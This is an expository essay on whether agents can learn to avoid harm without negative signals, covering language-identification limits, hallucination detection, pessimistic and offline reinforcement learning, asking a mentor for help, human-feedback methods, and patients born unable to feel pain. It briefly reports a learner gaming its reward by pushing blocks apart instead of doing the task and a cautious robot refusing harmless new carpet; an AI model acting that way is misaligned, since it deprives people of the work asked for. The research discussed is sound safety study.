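A robot might learn from examples of good behaviour instead of rewards, such as recordings of routes taken by careful porters. Computer scientists have studied this kind of learning since 1967, when E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language from correct sentences alone. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes his model as a game. An opponent picks one set from a known list and shows the learner its members one at a time, in any order,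 but must eventually show every member. The learner guesses which set it is after each example, and wins if its guesses are all correct from some point on.

Gold showed that some lists make this impossible. One such list contains every finite set of whole numbers, along with the set of all whole numbers. The opponent shows 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses {1}, which it must eventually do because {1} could be the answer. The opponent then shows 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}, and so on. If this continues forever, the opponent shows every whole number, so the right answer is the infinite set, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets. A learner that guessed the infinite set early and stuck to it would fail whenever the answer was finite.

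Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call the underlying difficulty over-generalisation. If the learner guesses a set that is too large, no correct example can contradict the guess. For the robot, the rule "every route is safe" fits any collection of safe routes, including the porters' recordings.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists can be learned. Each set $L$ on the list must have a *tell-tale*, a finite group of its members such that no other set on the list both contains the group and lies entirely inside $L$. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess $L$ without risk of choosing too large a set.

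Suppose the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. The number 2 is a tell-tale for the even numbers, because the only sets that contain it are the even numbers and the set of all whole numbers. A learner can therefore win by always guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. (Karbasi and colleagues present this list as one for which their task is impossible, but it satisfies Angluin's condition as they state it.)

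Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a program can detect *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models sometimes produce. The detector sees a stream of true statements, can check whether the model would produce any given statement, and must decide whether all the model's outputs are true. They prove that this is possible for exactly those lists that satisfy Angluin's condition, and most lists do not satisfy it.

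One half of their proof turns a detector into a learner. The learner treats each candidate set as if it were a language model's output and uses the detector to check whether it contains anything false. The true examples rule out candidates that leave something out, and the detector rules out those that include too much. Gold's problem can't always be solved, so detection isn't always possible either.

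The result changes if somebody also supplies false statements labeled as false. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of them, and raises the alarm if it would. This works for every list because every false statement eventually appears with its label, so if the model would produce any, the detector will reach one.

### What carries over to harm

A robot cannot learn the limits of safety from safe examples alone. If the rules it considers include "everything is safe", it needs either labelled examples of harm or some other reason to prefer a narrower rule.

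But a robot may be able to act safely without knowing where the boundary is. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) that a learner can always eventually produce only new, correct members of the set, even if it can never identify the set. With the multiples, a learner that has seen 12 can safely produce 24, 36 and 48 without knowing whether 6 is allowed, because every candidate that contains 12 contains those too. However, it may leave out much of the set, and later work found that covering more of it can be as hard as identifying it. So a robot that needs only some safe routes has a much easier task than one that has to find all of them or judge whether an unfamiliar route is safe.

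The positive result about labelled examples is of limited help because its detector relies on somebody eventually labelling every false statement. No one can list every way to injure a person, so a robot trained on a hundred labelled accidents has no guarantee of recognising the next kind. The theorem also gives no limit on how long the detector needs.

Unlike falsehood, harm is also often a matter of chance. In Gold's game, every example belongs to the right set, but a short cut that injures someone once in 1,000 trips will appear among the safe examples 999 times. A record of successful trips can therefore teach the robot to use it.

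A learner can do better if it knows how the examples were chosen. If somebody picks 20 numbers at random from 1 to 1,000, with repeats allowed, the chance that all are even is about one in a million, so a learner that sees only even numbers has good reason to suspect that odd numbers are excluded. A robot might similarly conclude that stairs are dangerous because porters never use them. But porters choose routes for convenience as well as safety, and may avoid the stairs only because their trolleys are heavy. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for randomly generated data, so randomness alone is not enough.

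These theorems apply to agents that see only good examples, not to all agents whose rewards are never negative. If the robot gets a reward of 4 for the corridor and 0 for an accident, it can compare good and bad outcomes, which Gold's learner can't do. The theorems also don't show that anyone has to be hurt, because someone can label a collision as wrong before any robot has caused one, and the label gives the robot the same information.

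### Exploring a dangerous world

An agent that was unsure about a danger could test it. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies what happens without this assumption.

They consider agents with a guarantee called *asymptotic optimality*. In any computable environment, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached. This is a modest requirement, because an agent trapped in a pit meets it by doing as well as it can there.

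Even so, the agent has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on some manoeuvre after ten attempts, it would fall short permanently in a world where those ten went the same way but the eleventh would have brought the highest possible reward for ever. The guarantee covers that world because a computer could simulate it. The same argument applies after a thousand attempts, so the agent has to repeat every manoeuvre endlessly, in every recognisable situation that keeps arising. The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to get nearly the highest reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop looking.

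If a manoeuvre has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has about a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 500 attempts, and that chance falls towards zero with further attempts. With probability 1, the agent will either be destroyed or reach a position from which it can no longer cause its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself.

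One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

The theorem applies to any event, including harm to others. An agent with this guarantee will eventually injure a passer-by, unless it loses the ability to do so. Unlike the agent's own destruction, such an injury might not end its experiments, and the same reasoning would then apply to a second injury and a third.

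An agent can avoid this outcome if its designers give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to at least 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt would then give an expected average of at most about 0.46, so the agent stops exploring.

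The agent may miss the better action forever, but Cohen and colleagues think that it is reasonable to stop exploring when exploration can be fatal. Nothing in this example is dangerous, and the agent stops only because it expects to lose some reward by trying again. If it thought the second action might destroy it, it would have reason to stop sooner or never start. An agent that gave destruction zero probability would not have that reason, and an agent whose rewards were unaffected by harm to others would have no such reason to avoid an action that hurt somebody else.

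## Can uncertainty alone make an agent cautious?

An agent can avoid a danger it has never met if it assumes that anything it has little or no data about has low value. Researchers call this rule *pessimism*. Suppose a basement passage also leads to the office, and the delivery robot has never used it. A pessimistic robot will avoid the passage without ever having been harmed there or warned about it, even if the passage is safe.

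Pessimism makes an agent cautious about *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, but not about chance. A robot that has taken the short cut 100,000 times and recorded every injury can estimate the 1 per cent risk very precisely. Pessimism then adds almost no caution, even though each trip still carries that risk.

### The worst of several guesses

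A pessimistic agent needs some measure of its uncertainty. One common measure uses an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn from the same experience. Each network starts from different random numbers and sees the examples in a different order. Training pushes the networks towards the same predictions for familiar situations but not for unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the prediction is a guess.

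Suppose the robot has five networks that all predict a reward of 4 for the corridor, but predict 12, 10, 9, 3 and 1 for the basement. The average for the basement is 7, so a robot that uses the average will go there. A robot that uses only the lowest prediction will value the basement at 1 and stay in the corridor. It will also stay if it averages the two lowest predictions, which gives 2, but it will go to the basement if it averages the three lowest, which gives 4.3. The designers can therefore set the degree of caution by choosing how many of the lowest predictions to average.

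Mohammedalamen and colleagues used this idea for their digit agent, which could always earn a guaranteed 0.25 by asking for help. They trained 2,000 networks on the digits, then improved the agent's policy over 100 rounds. In each round they drew $N$ networks, picked the $k$ under which the current policy did worst, and shifted the policy towards actions that would have done better on average across those $k$. When $k$ equals $N$, this is an ordinary average over all the networks drawn.

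The most cautious setting used the worst 1 of 20 networks. With this setting, the agent asked for help with 89 per cent of the clothing pictures when it handled them one at a time, but with only 29 per cent when it handled them as a collection. The rates differ because the program can pick the network that predicts the lowest reward for each picture when it handles them singly. For the whole collection, it has to pick a network whose predictions are low on average, and a network that predicts a low reward for calling a boot a 3 may predict a high one for calling a shirt a 3.

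Pictures of letters produced the same pattern at lower rates, with 68 per cent for single pictures and at most 6 per cent for the collection. According to the main text, the agent mostly failed to ask about letters that look like digits, such as *o* and *z*, although an appendix states the opposite. Caution hindered the agent very little on familiar kinds of pictures. On new pictures of digits, every version was right at least 96.9 per cent of the time, and even the most cautious versions asked for help with fewer than 2 per cent.

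### What the agent has to know first

Uncertainty doesn't explain why the agent chose to ask for help. In an earlier version of the paper, Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the reason is the constant reward for asking. If training favours networks with small internal weights, each network will learn to ignore the picture when it predicts this reward and simply output 0.25. All the networks then agree about asking for help, even for pictures unlike any they have seen, and disagree about everything else. (In the published experiments, the usual setting for encouraging small weights was at zero, so any such preference must have come from the training method itself.)

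A test with less training data supports this explanation. The researchers added random noise to the rewards, so the networks could no longer learn from one example that asking for help always gave about the same reward. They trained networks on 1, 10 or 100 per cent of the 60,000 pictures of digits. With 1 per cent, or 600 pictures, counting only the worst guesses no longer made the agent ask for help more often. With 10 per cent it did, and the effect was stronger than with the full set.

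So the agent with the least knowledge was not the most cautious. If an agent is equally unsure about every action, pessimism lowers its estimates of all of them equally and gives it no reason to prefer one. The digit agent needed to be confident about at least one option, and it gained that confidence from experience with rewards.

It also needed the reward for asking for help to be high enough. When the researchers lowered that reward to 0.1, the cautious agents asked less often, and when they raised it to 0.5, the agents asked about nearly every unfamiliar picture. The agent compares a reward it can predict confidently with its worst estimates for the alternatives, without having learned that help is safe. This can go wrong if the confident prediction stops being accurate. A robot that had always received 0.25 for reversing a metre would confidently predict 0.25 for reversing at the top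 of the stairs.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tried a version without a help button. The agent could only name a digit $a$ from 0 to 9, and it earned $a+1$ if it was right and $-(a+2)/9$ if it was wrong. A blind guess earns −0.1 on average whatever the digit, but a wrong 9 loses about 1.22 and a wrong 0 only about 0.22. The more pessimistic the agent was, the lower the numbers it gave to pictures of clothing, even though nobody had marked any action as the careful one. In another version, the help button worked only when a signal was on, and pressing it at other times brought the largest penalty. The cautious agents used the button when the signal was on and chose low numbers when it was off.

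These versions penalise wrong answers, but each picture is a separate decision, so adding 11/9 to every reward would remove the penalties without changing the best choices.

In the driving task, by contrast, the agent was penalised for collisions during training. It drove a car up a small grid with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. It earned 1 for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space it drove in a ditch, and lost twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches, but in the test they also appeared on the road. Agents that used average predictions drove at nearly full speed, while the pessimistic ones drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them less hard. The researchers explain that some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the pessimistic agents gave weight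 to those networks' predictions. Uncertainty therefore only helped the agent apply on the road what it had learned from being penalised in the ditch.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) rely entirely on such transfer in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*. Their agent first trains in simulated environments where crashes do no damage, then moves to a new environment where they would. For example, it trained on poles with lengths between 0.4 and 0.8 before it had to balance poles as long as 2.5. Its ensemble predicts what will happen next, whereas the driving agent already knew how the car would move and was unsure only about rewards. One version of the method judges each plan by the worst half of its predicted outcomes. Another subtracts a penalty for the predicted chance of a catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues report higher rewards and fewer catastrophic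 failures than with rival methods.

The first version of the method needs only rewards, so it can protect the agent from outcomes that would lower its reward. The second also needs someone to label catastrophic states during simulated training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that cuts a corner with its wheels on the kerb, which may earn more reward than staying on the road. An agent trained only on rewards has no basis for predicting a low reward for this, however pessimistic it is.

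### Staying inside the record

Pessimism is standard in offline learning, because an agent with only a fixed record can't test its guesses. A simple form subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows:

$$\text{pessimistic value} = \text{estimated value} - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the record contains 400 trips by the corridor, each worth 4. The corridor's pessimistic value is $4 - 10/20 = 3.5$. After one quick trip by the short cut, worth 10, the short cut's pessimistic value is $10 - 10 = 0$, so the robot avoids it. That value rises to 2.9 after a second quick trip and 4.2 after a third, so three trips without an accident are enough to send the robot past the stairs.

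The penalty also affects earlier decisions. If a recorded route leads to a place with no recorded way forward, that place's low value also lowers the value of the steps towards it, just as a penalty for a fall can. The robot therefore avoids the unknown several steps in advance. A robot that just copied recorded actions would consider only the next step, and could follow a route to the point where the record stops.

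*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that this effect can be strong enough to produce good behaviour when the rewards are wrong. In its simplest example, an agent moves around a grid containing a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for the key and −1 for the lava. The training data records clumsy attempts, which ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. The researchers replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards reversed, so that the lava counted as good and the key as bad. A pessimistic algorithm learned the same successful route to the key each time, while an agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

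The algorithm initially assigns a very low value to anything it has no data about, including what would have happened after an attempt stopped early. It therefore favors long attempts over short ones, and in this record the longest attempts were the ones that reached the key.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner behaves as if it were under a constraint that nobody wrote down:

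$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\tilde R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[U] \le 0$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the total of the possibly wrong rewards, and $U$ is the time-discounted count of steps at which the agent does something with no example in its data. The *data support* is the set of situations and actions that have examples. The agent first stays within the data support and then collects as much reward as it can there.

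The constraint can override bad rewards because the assumed value of the unknown has no natural floor. If no reward is below −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the worst possible return inside the record is −100. With such rewards, the settings that Li and colleagues used for their two most pessimistic algorithms let an estimate fall as low as −200. An unknown action can then look worse than any known one. (Adding a positive constant to every reward has a milder effect of this sort.)

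### What the proof assumes

The theorem about good performance under wrong rewards has three main conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, the record must cover everything the best policy would do, and the record must have what Li and colleagues call a *positive data bias*. A record has this bias if any policy that stays inside it and does well by the wrong rewards also does nearly as well as possible by the true ones.

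An expert's record has this bias if the expert always acted in the best way, because the robot can then stay inside the record only by doing the same. A record of unskilled attempts can also have it if the longer attempts are the better ones. A record of every route through the building, good and bad, does not have it, because the robot can stay inside the record in many ways and needs the rewards to choose among them.

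The guarantee of safety requires less. If the record covers only safe states, and some safe policy stays inside it, the agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the rewards are. The first condition is hard to meet because somebody has to know which states are safe.

The researchers tested the theory on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its true reward includes a bonus for every step it stays up, so reversing the reward turns that bonus into a penalty. An agent that was free to experiment with the reversed rewards could do well by falling over early. The researchers instead trained a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC on reversed rewards, using records of a hopper that had moved at random and stayed up for only 22 steps on average. The trained agent still stayed up for 959 of a possible 1,000 steps, compared with 93 from copying the recorded actions. It was better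 at staying up than at moving, and scored about 30, compared with about 109 for records from an expert.

When trained on records of better hopping, the same algorithm scored between 91 and 94 with each set of wrong rewards and 85 with the true ones. When trained on more varied records with reversed rewards, it still stayed upright for about 910 steps, but it scored 48, compared with 102 with the true rewards. This fits the theory, because varied records contain more ways to stay upright without moving forward.

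Two popular algorithms with less dependable pessimism did much worse in some tests. One of them, given records of a two-legged walker that had stayed up for 840 steps on average, kept it up for only 105 steps when every reward was zero. Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of the pessimism for each record and each set of rewards, keeping whichever setting got the best true score in trials. The true reward therefore had some influence even on agents that never received it, and someone who couldn't measure the true score could not have tuned them this way.

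### Is a missing fall a negative signal?

Li and colleagues deleted the final step of every fall from the hopper's and walker's records before training with the wrong rewards. The agents that stayed upright had therefore never seen a fall, which looks like a clear case of learning to avoid harm from good examples alone.

But the method worked only if the falls were removed from the records. In these records a fall leads to an end state, which the algorithm treats as a place where the agent can remain for ever. If the falls are left in, an agent can stay within familiar states by lying on the floor. In tests with a simulated robot arm, the researchers instead marked the end of each successful attempt as a state that lasts for ever. They point out that without this mark the arm's records would generally have no helpful bias, since every attempt would last for 500 steps. Somebody therefore had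 to decide which endings were bad and should be deleted, and which were good and should be kept.

An experienced observer could find the dangerous poses in the hopper's record by looking for where attempts stop, and a pessimistic algorithm does something similar. Results from a third simulated robot, the half-cheetah, support this reading. Its episodes never end early, so all its recorded attempts have the same length, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the data. With a mixed record of ordinary and expert running, for instance, ATAC scored 92 with the true rewards and between 41 and 46 with the wrong ones.

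An appendix tries to separate the effect of the deletions from that of the wrong rewards by training agents on the true rewards with the falls removed. Li and colleagues conclude that removing the falls made little difference to their two most pessimistic algorithms, which is true for most of the records. But on the record of random hopping, it raised ATAC's average from 79 steps to 567 with no change in the rewards. Much of the improvement that seemed to come from wrong rewards on that record may therefore have come from the missing falls.

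A record cut short at failures contains a negative signal under the wide definition, but it contains no penalty. Nobody needs to have been hurt, either, because a supervisor can stop a trip, and so end the record, before an accident. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage in medicine, where learning from failures could mean harming patients first.

This kind of cut can also protect other people, which forgone reward often can't do. If a supervisor stops the delivery robot whenever it approaches someone on the stairs, the record will contain no examples of passing a person there, and a pessimistic robot will avoid doing so even if a collision wouldn't reduce its reward. This works only if the robot's sensors detect people. Otherwise, uninterrupted trips across an empty landing will make an occupied one seem familiar too.

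Li and colleagues took 16 sets of records from a safety benchmark in which simulated vehicles had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. They deleted every step that carried a safety penalty and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the benchmark's penalty limit in 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialised safety algorithm for each task, which could learn from the penalties directly, did so in 7. In the four circle tasks, ATAC's penalties were about 2.8 to 6 times the limit. These are averages over only three training runs, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The agents never saw a penalised step, but the deletion used a complete set of penalty labels, so the experiment shows that an agent can do without examples of harm when its trainers have them.

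### Asking before acting

A pessimistic agent that encounters something new can ask someone more knowledgeable for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can keep an agent safe without constant supervision. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a vehicle crash or a serious medical error.

At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The chance of getting through the step without a catastrophe is $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, so the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

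$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The agent never sees these chances. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it does not need to cause or even witness a catastrophe.

Most theories of learning count an agent as successful if its mistakes become rare on average. By that standard, 1,000 mistakes in a million steps is a good record, even though a single mistake may be a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues instead require that the agent's total chance of avoiding catastrophe approach the mentor's, and that the share of steps on which it asks for help shrink towards zero.

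Their first result is that no method can promise both in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would never cause one. This holds although they already assume that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the assumption is

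$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is how much difference it makes to follow, in situation $x$, advice given for situation $x'$. The right side is the distance between the two situations multiplied by a constant $L$. Suppose situations differ only in the weight of the parcel, and $L$ is 0.001 per kilogram. If the mentor showed the robot how to carry 10 kilograms down a ramp, doing the same with 12 kilograms adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. With 60 kilograms it could add up to 5 points, and the robot would do better to ask.

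The second result is that an agent can keep both promises if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are never fatal. For some families this holds whatever situations arise, but for others the situations must be partly random. One example that needs randomness is the rule "use the ramp if the parcel is lighter than some cutoff". An opponent who picked parcels ever closer to the cutoff could keep the robot uncertain forever, but parcels with partly random weights will seldom be that close.

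The agents that Cohen and colleagues studied had to keep trying every manoeuvre, and so ended up destroyed or incapacitated. An agent with a mentor can learn about a manoeuvre without trying it. The proof doesn't depend on who the catastrophe would harm, so it covers harm that doesn't affect the agent, as long as the mentor avoids it. If the mentor doesn't notice people on the stairs, the robot won't learn to notice them either.

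The guarantee also describes what happens as the number of steps grows without limit. It assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy and is available whenever the agent asks. A real supervisor may be asleep or answer too late to stop a moving robot.

### The unfamiliar and the harmful

Pessimism and requests for help both depend on the agent recognising that it is somewhere new. An ensemble detects novelty when its networks disagree, so it can miss something new that resembles something old. If all the networks read a letter *o* as a zero, there is no disagreement to detect. Similarly, every network may mistake a glass door at the foot of a ramp for an open doorway, and the robot will then drive into it.

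The opposite mistake is to avoid harmless things because they are new. After somebody lays a new carpet in the corridor, the robot may refuse to cross it or ask for help every few metres. Each request takes little effort to answer, but people who receive a hundred requests about carpet may stop reading them carefully and miss one about the stairs.

Harm in the familiar data is a more serious problem. If the recorded trips include collisions, a pessimistic robot will treat them as normal. It may even stick to them more firmly than an ordinary robot would, because the alternatives are unknown. Li and colleagues warn that an agent trained in this way can reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabeling the data with new rewards may not easily correct them. Their main result is that such an agent can behave well despite wrong rewards, and the same insensitivity to rewards can keep correct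 ones from fixing bad behavior.

This limits how well uncertainty can protect other people. In a new place, some of the robot's networks will probably predict a low reward for some reason, so the robot keeps away and the people there are safe from it. In a place it knows well, all the networks predict that passing close to people won't lower the reward, and more experience brings their predictions closer together.

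Designers can't solve this by making the agent more pessimistic. In the example with 400 recorded trips, raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 lowers the corridor's value to $4 - 100/20 = -1$. If the robot has stood in the post room so often that it values doing so at roughly 0, it will now stay there and deliver no parcels. The higher setting gives no extra protection from the stairs, because a lower one already kept the robot in the corridor.

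Staying still is also safe only when nothing else is going wrong. If the building fills with smoke, both the corridor and the post room become unfamiliar. Pessimism then lowers the value of every option, and the robot picks the one whose worst-case guess is least bad.

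## Can harm be learned about without being undergone?

A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called *congenital insensitivity to pain*. They have to learn about burns and broken bones without the pain that other people learn from, so their medical records give some idea of what can replace it.

*Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults born unable to feel pain, all of normal intelligence. Three had bitten off the tip of their tongue as children, three had broken limbs, and all five had lost the ends of fingers or toes after small injuries became infected. One had lost a leg below the knee to infection. The inability to feel pain may not explain all of this damage, because their form of the condition also makes infections more common, for unknown reasons.

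*Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* covers a larger group, 181 patients with a related condition in which people also cannot sweat. Of these patients, 75 per cent had injured themselves and 64 per cent had fractures or deformed joints. But 75 per cent also had an intellectual disability, so we can't tell from these figures how much the lack of pain and difficulty in learning each contributed to the injuries.

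### What teaching can and can't replace

*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Cox, Sheynin et al., 2010) describes a British girl who began biting her fingers at six months, when she was teething, and showed no distress at the damage. By the time she was five, adults had got her to stop through teaching and reasoning, and the sight of blood upset her. Teaching worked for an act she could see and control, but it didn't help when she broke a bone in her foot at four. She showed no sign of pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone took an X-ray.

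People learn from pain what to avoid next time, and pain also alerts them to damage as it happens. Explanation can partly replace pain for learning what to avoid, but it is a very poor substitute for the alert. Cox and colleagues also describe three Bedouin sisters with the condition. One had a broken shoulder that was noticed only because it swelled, and another had a broken shin that was noticed because she limped. The 42-year-old man in *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* often burned his fingers on cigarettes after he took up smoking. He presumably knew that cigarettes were hot, but he felt no pain when one touched his skin. In his thirties, his joints became swollen and deformed from fractures and repeated small injuries that he hadn't felt.

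Doctors advise people like this to inspect their hands, feet and joints every day, which is a slow substitute for the sense they lack. The delivery robot would have the same problem if it knew that collisions were bad but couldn't detect one.

Some people seem to cope better. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a woman of 37 whose recorded injuries date from childhood and whose fractures were fairly minor. Habib and colleagues (2019) describe a woman in her sixties who felt little pain and almost no anxiety, scoring zero on a standard anxiety questionnaire. She needed hardly any pain relief after a hand operation that most people find very painful. She had often cut or burned herself without noticing, and sometimes discovered a burn only when she smelled it. Yet doctors did not recognise anything unusual until she was in her mid-sixties. It seems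 that an adult can get by with very little pain or fear, at least if she has other senses and other people to rely on.

These people still lose fingers and teeth, and they can regret it. The five adults felt the full range of emotions, including painful ones. These people lack only one fast negative signal, so their cases don't show that anyone can manage without bad outcomes. Their cases also don't test David Pearce's gradients of well-being, because no graded pleasure has replaced their pain.

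People born without pain offer some evidence about harm to others. *Walking a fine line*, a paper on empathy in doctors, describes a brain-scanning study by Danziger and colleagues in which such people watched others in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which usually respond to such scenes, responded in them too. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* adds that they also used extra areas at the front of the brain, so they may have been working out what the other person felt. Recognising an injury to somebody else apparently doesn't depend on having felt a similar one, but a brain scan can't show whether that recognition makes a person careful.

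### Learning fear from other people

Most people learn about most dangers second-hand. In *Learned Fear of "Unseen" Faces After Pavlovian, Observational, and Instructed Fear*, Olsson and Phelps (2004) compared three ways of learning fear. Volunteers saw photographs of angry faces, one of which signalled an electric shock. One group received the shocks, another watched somebody else receive them, and the experimenters told a third group which face would come with shocks. Olsson and Phelps measured fear by small changes in how much the volunteers' skin sweated.

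When the volunteers could see the faces clearly, all three groups reacted more strongly to the dangerous one. The researchers then flashed each face very briefly and followed it immediately with another picture, so the volunteers weren't aware of having seen the face. Those who had received shocks or watched someone else receive them still reacted to the dangerous face, but those who had only been warned about it did not. Watching therefore had an effect closer to that of first-hand experience than a verbal warning did.

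The warning came from another person's shock in one case and from the experimenters' words in the other. Both groups could use it because they already knew what pain was like. An agent that had never experienced anything bad would need another way to understand that the warning mattered. For a machine, the simplest way is to attach a number or a label to the warning.

### Judging behaviour that never happened

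Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, let a person judge an agent's mistakes before it makes them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world responds to actions. It then uses the model to invent short stretches of behaviour, and a user marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe. From these labels the program learns to predict the user's verdict, and it scores a step by

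$$\hat R = p_{\text{good}}R_{\text{good}} + p_{\text{neutral}}R_{\text{neutral}} + p_{\text{unsafe}}R_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where each $p$ is the predicted probability of a label. The rewards only have to come in the right order. They could be 2, 1 and 0, in which case a step that is 90 per cent likely to be unsafe and otherwise neutral scores 0.1. The word "unsafe" is a negative signal even if no reward is below zero.

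The program invents four kinds of behaviour for the user to judge. Some examples are those whose predicted score is most uncertain, and others are unlike anything the user has judged before. The program also searches for the behaviour it currently rates highest, which exposes cases where it wrongly rates bad behaviour as good, and the behaviour it rates lowest, which provides more examples of disasters to learn from.

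In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square to a goal in one corner without entering a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started beside the goal, so it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test it started on the trap's side. Agents that had learned from labels on their real movements recognised none of the unsafe positions, and 75 per cent of their attempts ended in the trap. ReQueST recognised them all, and its agent never entered the trap.

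Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that inventing situations freely should help. A program that knew the right answers stood in for the user, and ReQueST could query it about any point in the square, including points the agent couldn't reach. In a car-racing game, where strange images are hard for a user to judge, ReQueST did best when its queries were limited to realistic behaviour.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the idea with real people and a harder task. The agent collected up to three apples in a simulated 3D arena and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors explored the arena for a total of 160 hours, with instructions to stay safe. The researchers used the recordings to train a model that could generate video of what an action would lead to. Contractors then spent 10 hours watching these generated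 clips and drawing a curve for each, between −1 and 1, to show how well things were going. The curve was supposed to drop below zero when the agent was near the edge of the arena.

A standard learner eventually collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all due to contractors' mistakes. The resulting agent was less capable, collecting two apples on average.

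The researchers also removed every recording that contained an unsafe moment, retrained the video model and collected new curves. The new agent was about as safe as the old one. Neither the agent nor its video model had encountered a fall, which makes this one of the clearest cases of an agent avoiding a harm it has never been shown. But people had marked the approach to the edge as bad, which they could do because the danger is visible before the fall. Rahtz and colleagues contrast this with a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where nothing looks wrong until the grip opens. They suggest letting such a robot learn with plastic cups.

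They also consider whether an agent could stay close to good behaviour with nothing pushing it away from bad behaviour. This might work for the cup, since the robot only has to keep its grip closed. It would not have worked in their second arena, where the distance between two blocks set the agent's reward. The standard learner pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, got a permanently high reward and hardly did the task. The blocks stood on the way to the apples, so an agent drawn only to apples would have bumped into them.

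### Practising where nobody gets hurt

An agent can also learn from accidents in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues, who trained an agent to balance short poles before testing it on long ones, ran a similar experiment with a simulated car. The car practised turning a corner while its width varied between 0.05 and 0.1, and a program labelled each moment when it touched the side of the road. The researchers then increased the width to 0.2, at which a tight turn would hit the edge, and gave each method ten attempts. Only the version that penalised predicted contact with the roadside got round the corner. It drove more slowly and swung wide, while the other methods hit the edge on nearly every attempt.

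The labels seem to have mattered more than caution in general. In another test, a simulated robot had to run with a disabled front foot after practising with other joints disabled. The version with catastrophe labels scored about 1,400 points, the same kind of agent with no caution scored nearly 1,200, and a version that was cautious only about low rewards scored 750. In that last version, hitting its head on the floor was not labelled a catastrophe and counted only as a poor result.

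These "new" settings were also simulated, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether what is learned in a simulator carries over to a real street. For the longest poles, every method still failed on nearly every attempt, and caution only delayed the fall. The simulator also has to include the harm that the system should learn to avoid. If the delivery robot practises on a staircase without people, it won't learn about knocking anyone over, however many times it falls.

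### Stopping the action in time

In both of these approaches someone judges a rehearsal, but in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) a person watched the agent act for real. Whenever the agent chose a dangerous action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for the attempt. After about four and a half hours, a second program trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking permanently.

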